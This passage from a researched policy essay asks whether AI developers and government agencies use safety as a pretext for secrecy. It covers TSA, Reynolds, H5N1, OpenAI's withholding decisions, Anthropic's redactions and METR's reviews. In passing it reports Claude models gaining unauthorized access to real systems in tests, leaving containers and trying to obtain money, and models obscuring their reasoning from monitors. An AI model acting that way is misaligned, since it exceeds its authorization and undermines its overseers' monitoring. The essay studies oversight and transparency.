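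Neither question settles why the Air Force withheld the report, so the pretext in *Reynolds* is suspected but not proven. The court's account contains no document, comparable to Bayer's January presentation, in which an official proposes secrecy to hide the negligence. Finletter and Harmon may have feared that details of a bomber's failures would help the Soviet Union. They may also have been glad to keep the negligence out of court, or that may have been their only concern.

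The withheld text was material because it described the negligence that the widows were trying to prove. A judge who read the report at the time might have released that part and removed the references to the electronics and the squadron. This would have been harder if the Air Force had persuaded him that the ordinary workings of a B-29 were secret too. But the Air Force didn't have to argue that in detail, because it won without showing the report to a judge.

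Finletter's wording also shows how vagueness protects whoever claims secrecy. If he had sworn that the report described the electronic equipment in detail, the declassified text would have proved him wrong. But his claim covered almost anything about a plane's operation, so the text could not disprove it. An AI developer's claim that it is withholding "information concerning our safeguards" would be similarly hard to prove false.

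### TSA's security label

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applies the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) label to its own records, which exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act. As with classified information, officials may not use the label to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) found that TSA had improperly used the label to keep some information from the public. Staff for the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform wrote the report jointly.

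The committee's staff could compare what TSA's leaders did with what the agency's own specialists had advised. Career employees in TSA's SSI Office advised on what qualified as SSI. The administrator could overrule them but was supposed to explain the decision in writing.

In October 2009 several news organizations requested a video of Representative Jason Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. TSA's Sensitive Security Information (SSI) Office reviewed the video and found no SSI in it. Lee Kair, the head of TSA's security operations, objected to releasing it. The agency's chief counsel suggested a meeting to reconsider the office's decision, but she was already asking how quickly the agency could mask the part that showed Chaffetz being patted down, "to deal with Lee's concern". TSA released the video with the pat-down blurred.

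Andrew Colsky, who ran the SSI Office, wrote to his staff that nothing in the regulation or the office's guidance suggested that the blurred portion was SSI. He thought it would have been worth considering whether the video revealed what all the cameras in the area could see. Kair might have had an honest reason, since a video of a pat-down could show a smuggler where screeners do not check. Colsky was not present when Kair explained his concerns and didn't know what they were. The emails therefore prove that TSA's leaders overrode its specialists, but only suggest that they did so out of embarrassment.

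Colsky made a more serious allegation about records of the agency's body scanners. He testified that senior officials had put "extreme pressure" on staff to apply the label to information that was merely embarrassing, or that the officials didn't want a public interest group to have. He had overheard some of this and learned some of it secondhand.

The same leaders also released information that the specialists wanted to protect. TSA's press office repeatedly told reporters that air marshals had been aboard particular flights, although the marshals' service wanted that kept secret. Kip Hawley, then the administrator, defended one such release in June 2008, arguing that it had security benefits. That is possible, since news that marshals were on a plane might deter hijackers. Colsky complained that he could no longer sign court documents confirming that information was SSI, because he might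 see the same information on the news that day.

TSA treated images from its body scanners similarly. In 2008 its press office published some of them to reassure the public about privacy, against the advice of the SSI Office, which had designated them as SSI. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, requested uncensored scanner images a year later, the Department of Homeland Security withheld 2,000 of them. The different treatment may be partly justified, because an attacker could learn much more about what the machines miss from 2,000 images than from a few chosen by the press office. But the press office evidently didn't treat the SSI label as binding when publicity suited the agency.

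Colsky objected both when TSA withheld information and when it released the scanner images and the marshals' flights, which makes his complaints more credible than if he had simply disliked secrecy. But an agency can be inconsistent because it is badly organized. The Government Accountability Office had found in 2005 that TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could decide, and an internal TSA memo from that period described the process as often ad hoc and confused. The evidence of pretext is narrower, in that TSA's leaders tended to release information that made the agency look good and withhold information that did not.

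The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) treatment of Robert MacLean raises a different suspicion. In 2003 MacLean, an air marshal, revealed that the agency planned to take marshals off some flights despite warnings of an imminent hijacking plot. Members of Congress protested, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the plan, calling it a mistake. Three years later TSA labeled the information "sensitive security information" (SSI) and fired him for disclosing it.

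Revealing which flights have no marshals is plainly dangerous, and TSA could have had good reason to protect that information in 2003. By 2006 the plan was public and the agency had abandoned it, so labeling it could do little to protect passengers. The label did help TSA argue that MacLean had broken the rules. POGO's *The Fight Against Pseudo-Classification*, an article by a watchdog group, concludes that the agency was more interested in justifying the firing than in protecting sensitive information. A federal appeals court sided with MacLean in 2013, as did the Supreme Court in 2015, but both were deciding whether whistleblower law protected him, not why TSA had applied the label.

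The committee's staff found that TSA had significantly improved its labeling process after their investigation. But the problem extended beyond the officials they had interviewed. According to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general also concluded that TSA was "abusing its stewardship" of the SSI program.

### A dispute over a real hazard

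In 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials had a very different argument about two papers on bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each modified the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. Each group had submitted a paper explaining which mutations made this possible.

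The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the papers without certain details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted readers to have the most important conclusion, that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, but feared that the full papers would enable someone to make such a virus.

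The board changed its advice after about four months. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the authors presented more data and clarified their results, and they then revised their papers. At the end of March the board read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

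The majority reasoned that the mutations described in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the journal *Science* planned a related correction to Fouchier's paper. His virus had killed only ferrets that received extremely high doses directly into the windpipe, not ferrets that caught it from one another. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals, and feared that other countries would share less with the United States if the country seemed to be withholding information useful for public health.

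The six dissenters had read the same papers. They thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that the paper would do much good soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They thought too much attention to the laboratory mutations might even distract officials from more important ones in nature.

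Even the board's majority advised leaving out any additional information that would enable someone to construct a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that that information included some of what Fouchier had told the board. The board also wanted a secure way to share such findings with people who needed them to protect public health. Without one, a redaction would keep the information from health officials as well as from terrorists.

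Nothing in the record suggests that the board's original advice was a pretext, though a count of failed secrecy claims would probably include it. The board members had no obvious stake in keeping the mutations secret, and the scientists and journals would normally gain from publishing. The National Institutes of Health, which funded both studies, might have preferred less attention, but redacting the methods would not have hidden its role or the alarming result. The board also said what it feared, revised its view when it had new evidence, and published the minority's reasons along with its own.

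The 12 to 6 vote shows that experts with no evident commercial interest in the outcome can read the same text and disagree about whether it is too dangerous to publish. Reviewers of AI developers' redactions could face the same disagreement.

### How the evidence came out

In these cases, an admission, the later release of the hidden text, or inconsistent use of a secrecy label exposed a pretext or raised suspicion of one.

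| Case | Sign of a pretext | How it came out | Time from secrecy claim to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Chief executive's admission, supported by an internal presentation | Congressional investigation | About two months |
| *Reynolds* (disputed) | The released report described negligence and gave little detail about the secret equipment | Declassification, followed by a daughter's search | About fifty years |
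| TSA | Leaders withheld what specialists had cleared and released what specialists wanted withheld | Congressional interviews and internal emails | Nearly five years for the checkpoint video |

An admission is the strongest of these signs because it is direct evidence of motive. Bayer's was partly prompted, since Buckner made it to a congressional committee that was investigating the company's secrecy. Congress investigated so quickly because an explosion had killed two people next to a stockpile of MIC. A questionable redaction deep in a long risk report is unlikely to attract the same attention.

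These cases probably also make pretexts look easier to prove than they are. Bayer's staff put their reason in a presentation, and TSA's lawyers discussed the video by email. People who agree on a cover story in conversation leave much less evidence, so their cases are unlikely to become known.

The *Reynolds* evidence survived because the Air Force kept the accident report for half a century. Under a five-year retention rule like SB 53's, the Air Force could have destroyed the report more than forty years before Loether looked for it.

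## The reasons AI developers have given for secrecy

Bayer's motives became public because an employee wrote them down and the chief executive confirmed them to Congress. Nobody has produced similar evidence against an AI developer. The public record consists mostly of emails from a lawsuit, one frank interview, former employees' accounts and the companies' own explanations. It doesn't prove that any developer used safety as a pretext for secrecy, but it includes several cases in which a company had both commercial and safety reasons. In the clearest case, the company said it had both.

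### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to share its research, but its founders were already discussing exceptions. In November 2015, Sam Altman, now the chief executive, proposed to Elon Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk later sued the company, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles many of the messages that became public as a result.

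In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, understood the concern to be about a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump in which an AI system becomes far more capable than people. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

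Writing privately to colleagues, Sutskever gave safety as the reason for future secrecy and recruitment as a self-interested reason for openness. Two months later, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer saying that it was doing so for now because this would most benefit the world, but that it might later hold back a dangerous technology. He was candid about why OpenAI might become secretive but did not mention recruitment as a reason for being open.

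OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. The quotation ends in an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment. Readers could still find the remark, since OpenAI shared the emails with the post and UPI (2024) quoted the whole sentence.

These emails don't show that safety was a pretext for secrecy. They are also weak evidence of why OpenAI keeps secrets now, because they record its founders' views in 2016, when it had no product to protect.

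### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth that size and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts or spam.

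The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* sums up this decision as "too dangerous to release", as many people have. OpenAI was more tentative in its announcement, calling this an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field more time to discuss the implications before they did.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some complained that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without substantiating them.

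The charge of hype was plausible because OpenAI had known since 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, and a frightening model attracts attention. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

But OpenAI then did much as it had said it would, releasing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in those nine months the company's staff found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no direct misuse. The people involved showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which would make the announcement an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals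 could be misusing such models undetected.

Jack Clark, who had helped announce GPT-2 and was by then at Anthropic, reviewed the predictions five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had feared. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to justify its predictions. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had not tested whether GPT-2 could help someone impersonate another person.

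Clark suspects that OpenAI made matters worse by withholding GPT-2, because this provoked others to build and publish their own versions. Bostrom had similarly warned that concealing an idea can show others that it is valuable. In any case, OpenAI could not have kept the technology scarce for long. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and puts the cost five years later at about $250.

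OpenAI's forecast was wrong about timing and severity, but that doesn't show that its safety concern was a pretext. The company also doesn't appear to have been protecting a trade secret, since it published a technical paper, let outside researchers study the larger models, and gave the full model away after finding little misuse. Publicity could still have been a second motive, because OpenAI got attention whether or not the model was dangerous. But no published document shows that publicity drove the decision.

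*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, objected to the account of it that OpenAI gave in a later post about its approach to safety. A company's later explanation of its own caution is therefore poor evidence of what its staff thought at the time.

### GPT-4: two reasons in one sentence

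When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it was selling access to its models and had billions of dollars in investment, mostly from Microsoft. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how it had assembled the training data, and the training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

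OpenAI didn't say which items it withheld for safety reasons and which for commercial ones. The training method might help a reckless developer as well as a commercial rival. The model's exact size would help a rival estimate OpenAI's costs, but its use to a criminal is less clear. By giving both reasons for the whole list, OpenAI avoided having to defend the safety reason for any particular item.

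The next day, Sutskever, by then the chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. He explained that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same.

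This is the closest thing in the AI record to Buckner's admission about Bayer, but OpenAI had already disclosed its commercial motive in the report. It withheld information for both commercial and safety reasons and said so, which means the safety reason was not a pretext. If OpenAI had mentioned only safety, readers of the report would have needed the interview to learn that competition mattered more.

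Vincent also raised a possible third reason, that revealing the training data might expose OpenAI to copyright claims. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the company could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. If fear of lawsuits was part of the reason, the published explanation was incomplete. But his silence proves little, because he may have declined to answer on the instructions of the company's lawyers.

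Some of the information OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 was probably important. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic argued that people need to know what a model learned from in order to predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. OpenAI planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but didn't think individual companies should make such decisions alone.

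When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said that it had been "flat out" wrong to be open, because it makes no sense to open-source an extremely powerful technology. He predicted that within a few years everybody would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His explanation for the change is strange because in 2016 he had privately expected openness to be temporary for the same reason.

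Less than two years later, Altman said almost the opposite. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reports that he was talking about OpenAI's lack of openness, after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. He wanted OpenAI to consider publishing more research. Competition seems to have helped push OpenAI toward secrecy in 2023 and toward openness in 2025, which makes it harder to attribute either position to safety alone.

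### Hidden reasoning in o1

OpenAI's next well-known explanation concerned o1, a model it announced in September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which OpenAI hid from users, showing them a summary instead. The company said it had weighed the user's experience, its own competitive advantage, and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

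OpenAI's safety argument for hiding o1's reasoning was about monitoring the model, not about dangerous information. If OpenAI trained o1 to produce polite, acceptable reasoning, the model might learn to conceal what it was doing, and the reasoning would be less useful to the people monitoring it. OpenAI wanted to avoid this training but was unwilling to show users unfiltered text. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the company later published a warning about models obscuring their reasoning, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

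Still, that argument alone doesn't require secrecy. OpenAI could have left the reasoning untrained and published it anyway, accepting that some of it would be offensive or embarrassing. The commercial argument for hiding it is more direct, since competitors could presumably use the full text to train their own models. As with GPT-4, the company openly gave both safety and commercial reasons, so this was another case of mixed reasons and not a pretext. Outside safety researchers lost useful evidence either way. As one remedy, *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes giving them access to the full reasoning without publishing it.

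### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Companies don't have to give the public any reason for not publishing a research paper. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing.

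Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. The first motive is commercial. The second is partly to avoid embarrassment, yet the public would want to read a paper showing that Gemini is less safe than its rivals. However, the former researchers may not have known why managers held back any particular paper.

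Nothing in this account suggests that DeepMind told the public it was withholding the papers for safety, and "strategic" isn't a safety label. The account is therefore evidence of commercial secrecy, and possibly of hiding embarrassing results, but not of using safety as a pretext. It also suggests that a company can suppress an awkward finding without redacting anything, by not approving the paper for publication.

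At the other large developers, freedom to publish seems to vary with the researcher. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance there when publishing work that drew attention to extinction risks. Leo Gao, who also worked there, said the company published most of its research on such risks, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. A former policy researcher at OpenAI found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. A prominent Anthropic employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this would hurt it commercially, but added that it did not publish everything. These are a few people's impressions, and some are several years old.

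### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the harm it could do to other people's software. It offered the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organizations also got access.

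Anthropic's caution about releasing its model invited comparison with GPT-2 and suspicion of marketing. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted. The two views are compatible, because a company can get valuable publicity from an accurate warning.

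Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and built a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in a related system.

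An outside review supports the most important part of this. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. Stories about decades-old bugs probably got more public attention than exploit rates did, so the publicity may have exaggerated the model's ability to find flaws, even though the hazard from its ability to exploit them was real.

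Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for a time and committed up to $100 million in free usage, but the restricted program also gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to its best model, and they would pay once the credits ran out. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. This roughly followed the plan it had described in April to develop safeguards before releasing such models widely, but a company using a short delay to build demand might have done the same.

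The danger was real and Anthropic acted consistently with its stated reason for the restriction, so the evidence doesn't support calling that reason a pretext. The restriction also served the company's interests, but no published evidence shows how much they influenced the decision.

### Anthropic's answers to Congress

A dispute later that year concerned missing information about past incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in July the company reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately turned off, and a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet.

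On August 10 the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter to Anthropic requesting the logs and further details. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He wrote that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container, or whether Anthropic had told anyone. He also wrote that it had not fully explained how one model tried to obtain money and how close the model came to succeeding.

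Casar's letter quotes several passages from Anthropic's reply, but no reason the company gave for withholding the logs. He complains that the company left questions unanswered. He doesn't claim that it cited public safety, either sincerely or as a pretext.

The reasons Anthropic gave for leaving details out of its public account, such as protecting the affected organizations, could also apply to at least part of the logs. Anthropic was also still investigating, and METR was preparing an independent review. These reasons apply less to some questions, such as how often models had left their containers. An attacker would find that count hard to use, though two weeks may have been too little time to produce a reliable one.

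Anthropic assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behavior in all three incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the missing logs. He also wanted the results of follow-up experiments that Anthropic had described only briefly.

Anthropic did disclose some facts that made it look bad. It reported that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It also reported that in one case Mythos 5 recognized that an action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

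OpenAI had its own incidents that summer, and Casar (2026) sent it a similar complaint on the same day, partly about its failure to release logs. Yet his letter to Anthropic cited OpenAI's full technical report, published a week earlier, as a model of the depth he wanted. This suggests that a developer can explain an incident in detail without publishing the raw logs. The public evidence shows that Anthropic's reply was incomplete, but it does not show pretext or mixed motives.

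### Weakened commitments in public view

A developer that weakened a safety promise could try to hide the change behind a redaction. Anthropic made its recent changes in published documents, and they are a useful test because they were substantial and attracted a lot of criticism.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company withdrew a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. It explained that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It would hold itself to the stricter standard only while it was in the lead. The company also dropped its fixed safety levels in favor of making a "strong argument" that it had controlled each risk, and removed cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons from the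 dangers the policy covers.

Some changes, however, increased disclosure or oversight. Anthropic promised regular risk reports, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic later reworded two of the new policy's thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anyone comparing the two versions can see that the models might have met the old one.

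Because Anthropic published the changes, critics could object to them, as the Future of Life Institute did (see the first section). Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer also asked the company in April to explain changes to its safety policies. This counts against the idea that developers usually weaken their commitments through redactions.

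This evidence is biased, though, because outsiders can count only the changes they can see. A framework would be the hardest document to change secretly, since its purpose is to tell the public what the company has promised. A developer could more easily hide a failure to follow the framework. Anthropic also redacts parts of its risk reports, and readers can't tell from the published text whether any of the redacted passages conceals such a failure.

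Vaguer promises also reduce the need for secrecy. If a company promises to run a specific test before release and skips it, it has clearly broken the promise and may want to conceal that. There may be no breach to hide if the company promises only a strong argument and judges that argument itself. Zvi's main criticism of the new policy is that it depends on trusting Anthropic to make such judgments. Flexible language gives a later reviewer less to check, though it may be sensible when nobody knows what the right tests are.

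### Late reports and other methods

Some developers have released models without a safety report, rather than publishing one with redactions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two cases from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models. Some people argued that the promise didn't require publication on the day of release, so Google may not have broken it. But for weeks the public couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

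One report was late and the other was missing. Neither case is evidence of pretext, because as far as Transformer's account shows, neither developer had cited a public danger as its reason. The developers may have been in a hurry or considered the report unimportant. Readers who needed the results that month were worse off than they would have been with a redacted report, which would at least have given them the rest of the document.

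*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to distinguish four ways companies can obstruct knowledge of risks. The table applies these categories to a hypothetical developer that suspects its model would fail a safety test.

| Practice | What the developer could do | What a reader of its report would see |
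|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Skip the test, or choose an easier one | Perhaps nothing, unless the developer had promised the original test |
| Information visibility | Redact the result, omit it or publish it late | A mark if it redacts the result, but possibly nothing if it omits it |
| Perceived credibility | Publish the result but dismiss the test as unreliable | The result, with a reason to ignore it |
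| Information acknowledgment | Publish the result but deny that it indicates a serious risk | The result, without a warning |

Redaction is only one way to control what readers see, and a developer determined to deceive would often do better with a method that leaves no visible sign. All of these practices can also be innocent. Some tests are unreliable, and a company may reword a threshold because the old wording was bad.

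Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of remedy, and several address problems that a review of redactions would miss. Requiring companies to run experiments would help when they avoid producing evidence, and having outsiders assess the risks would leave less of the interpretation to the developer. Protecting whistleblowers could help with all four practices. Limits on confidentiality would address redactions more directly.

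They also suggest expanding legal privileges, which usually let someone keep information out of court. Presumably, a company will investigate its own risks more honestly if plaintiffs can't use everything it finds. Some additional secrecy toward the courts could then produce evidence that would otherwise never exist, but the public would benefit only if a regulator or some other independent reader could still see it.

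## What reviewers found when they read the unredacted reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has let the model evaluation group METR read the redacted parts of some Anthropic risk reports and publish an opinion on the redactions. In the two reviews of specific redactions, METR found the stated reasons mostly accurate and reported no pretext. It found bigger problems in the text Anthropic had published, and in evidence Anthropic had left out without saying so.

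### What METR checks

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company redacts text that would make misuse more likely, as well as commercially valuable details if the public wouldn't benefit enough to justify revealing them. Anthropic therefore has to weigh its commercial secrets against the public's interest, a step California's SB 53 doesn't require. But it does the weighing itself, and readers of the public version can't check the result.

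The company shares the redacted text with its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and some outside reviewers, and it asks the reviewers to comment on the redactions. This makes it riskier to mislabel a redaction, since many people who understand the subject could notice. But the public would learn of it only if one of them spoke up.

METR assesses Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. *Scope* is what kind of text Anthropic removed and how much. *Justification* is whether METR agrees with the stated reason for removing it. *Balance* is whether the redactions strike a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. *Materiality* is whether a redaction bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. This last criterion is narrower than whether the text would change a reader's judgment,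 because a redacted passage might be what persuaded METR to agree.

In the invented report with four black bars, a reviewer applying these criteria would see that one redaction hid a skipped test and no hazard. Redacting the description of the weapons filter would pass on justification, since an attacker could use the description. It might still fail on balance if the developer could safely have published a sentence about the filter's gaps.

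None of the four criteria covers motive, so METR's reviewers can identify a redaction whose stated reason doesn't fit the text, but they can't rule out that a reason that does fit is a pretext.

### The first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions that a misaligned AI model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of its report on August 20 and later revised it in response to reviewers. METR received both the unredacted report and the redacted version, so it could compare them.

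The redactions were fairly small. They covered details of Anthropic's data filtering and training methods, the differences between model generations, and the progress of some internal research. METR agreed that all of this either raised misuse risks or was commercially sensitive. It thought publishing any of it would do little for transparency or safety, and might do harm.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which readers can't check for themselves. However, METR could vouch only for the changes between the two versions, and comparing them couldn't reveal information that was in neither.

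Some of the redacted text was important evidence. Anthropic relied partly on an estimate of *effective compute* to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Effective compute is the computing power needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so a competitor could presumably use the estimate to judge how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving. METR recommended including a summary of the redacted evidence. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it still withheld both. METR thought withholding them was appropriate.

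The added summary helped the public only a little. Readers learned what kind of evidence Anthropic was relying on and that someone outside the company had seen it, but METR couldn't directly verify the estimate either. Still, the redacted text was important to the argument even though it was properly redacted, so readers couldn't tell from an honest label whether they had enough information. METR could get the summary added because it read the report before publication.

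### Five redactions and their labels

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the stated reason.

Four of the footnotes cited "intellectual property protection". METR considered these labels generally appropriate, but noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. The fifth footnote cited "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests the passage would also have revealed something about how Anthropic protects its own operations.

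Neither correction shows that a label was a pretext. The label on the commercially sensitive passage was overstated, but readers could correctly tell from it that Anthropic was protecting its business. The safety label was true but incomplete, so the passage it covered is probably a mixed redaction.

The corrections could matter more under a disclosure law. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, a form of intellectual property, but doesn't mention information that is merely commercially sensitive. If METR was right about the passage, and if SB 53 applied to the document, Anthropic might have needed another ground for that redaction. The EU's code would allow the redaction. SB 53 also lists the developer's cybersecurity separately from public safety, so a company that cites only public safety may be leaving out one of its legal grounds. However, METR was not giving a legal opinion,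 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company uses separate documents to address requirements that differ from the report's coverage.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. That would be a mild case of over-redaction, but METR didn't identify the passage, so readers can't ask for it. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

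This is good evidence about those five passages but weak evidence about Anthropic's redactions in general, because the sample is very small and includes only one hazard redaction. Anthropic also knew that METR would read the passages, which gave it a reason to label them carefully.

### A section without redactions

METR's next review was much less favorable, although Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covers about five pages of a report of roughly a hundred. In those pages, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating scientific research. (The appendix that Anthropic redacted, title included, is some forty pages later.)

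To answer the question, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its automated tests. The most important survey question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would have had to choose that answer, and the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance.

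Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Three thought it likely that the model could reach that level, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a no.

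METR's March review of the sabotage report said incorrectly that all five employees had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR had read every redacted passage in the report, but the mistake was in a published sentence, and METR discovered it only after Anthropic shared more about the survey.

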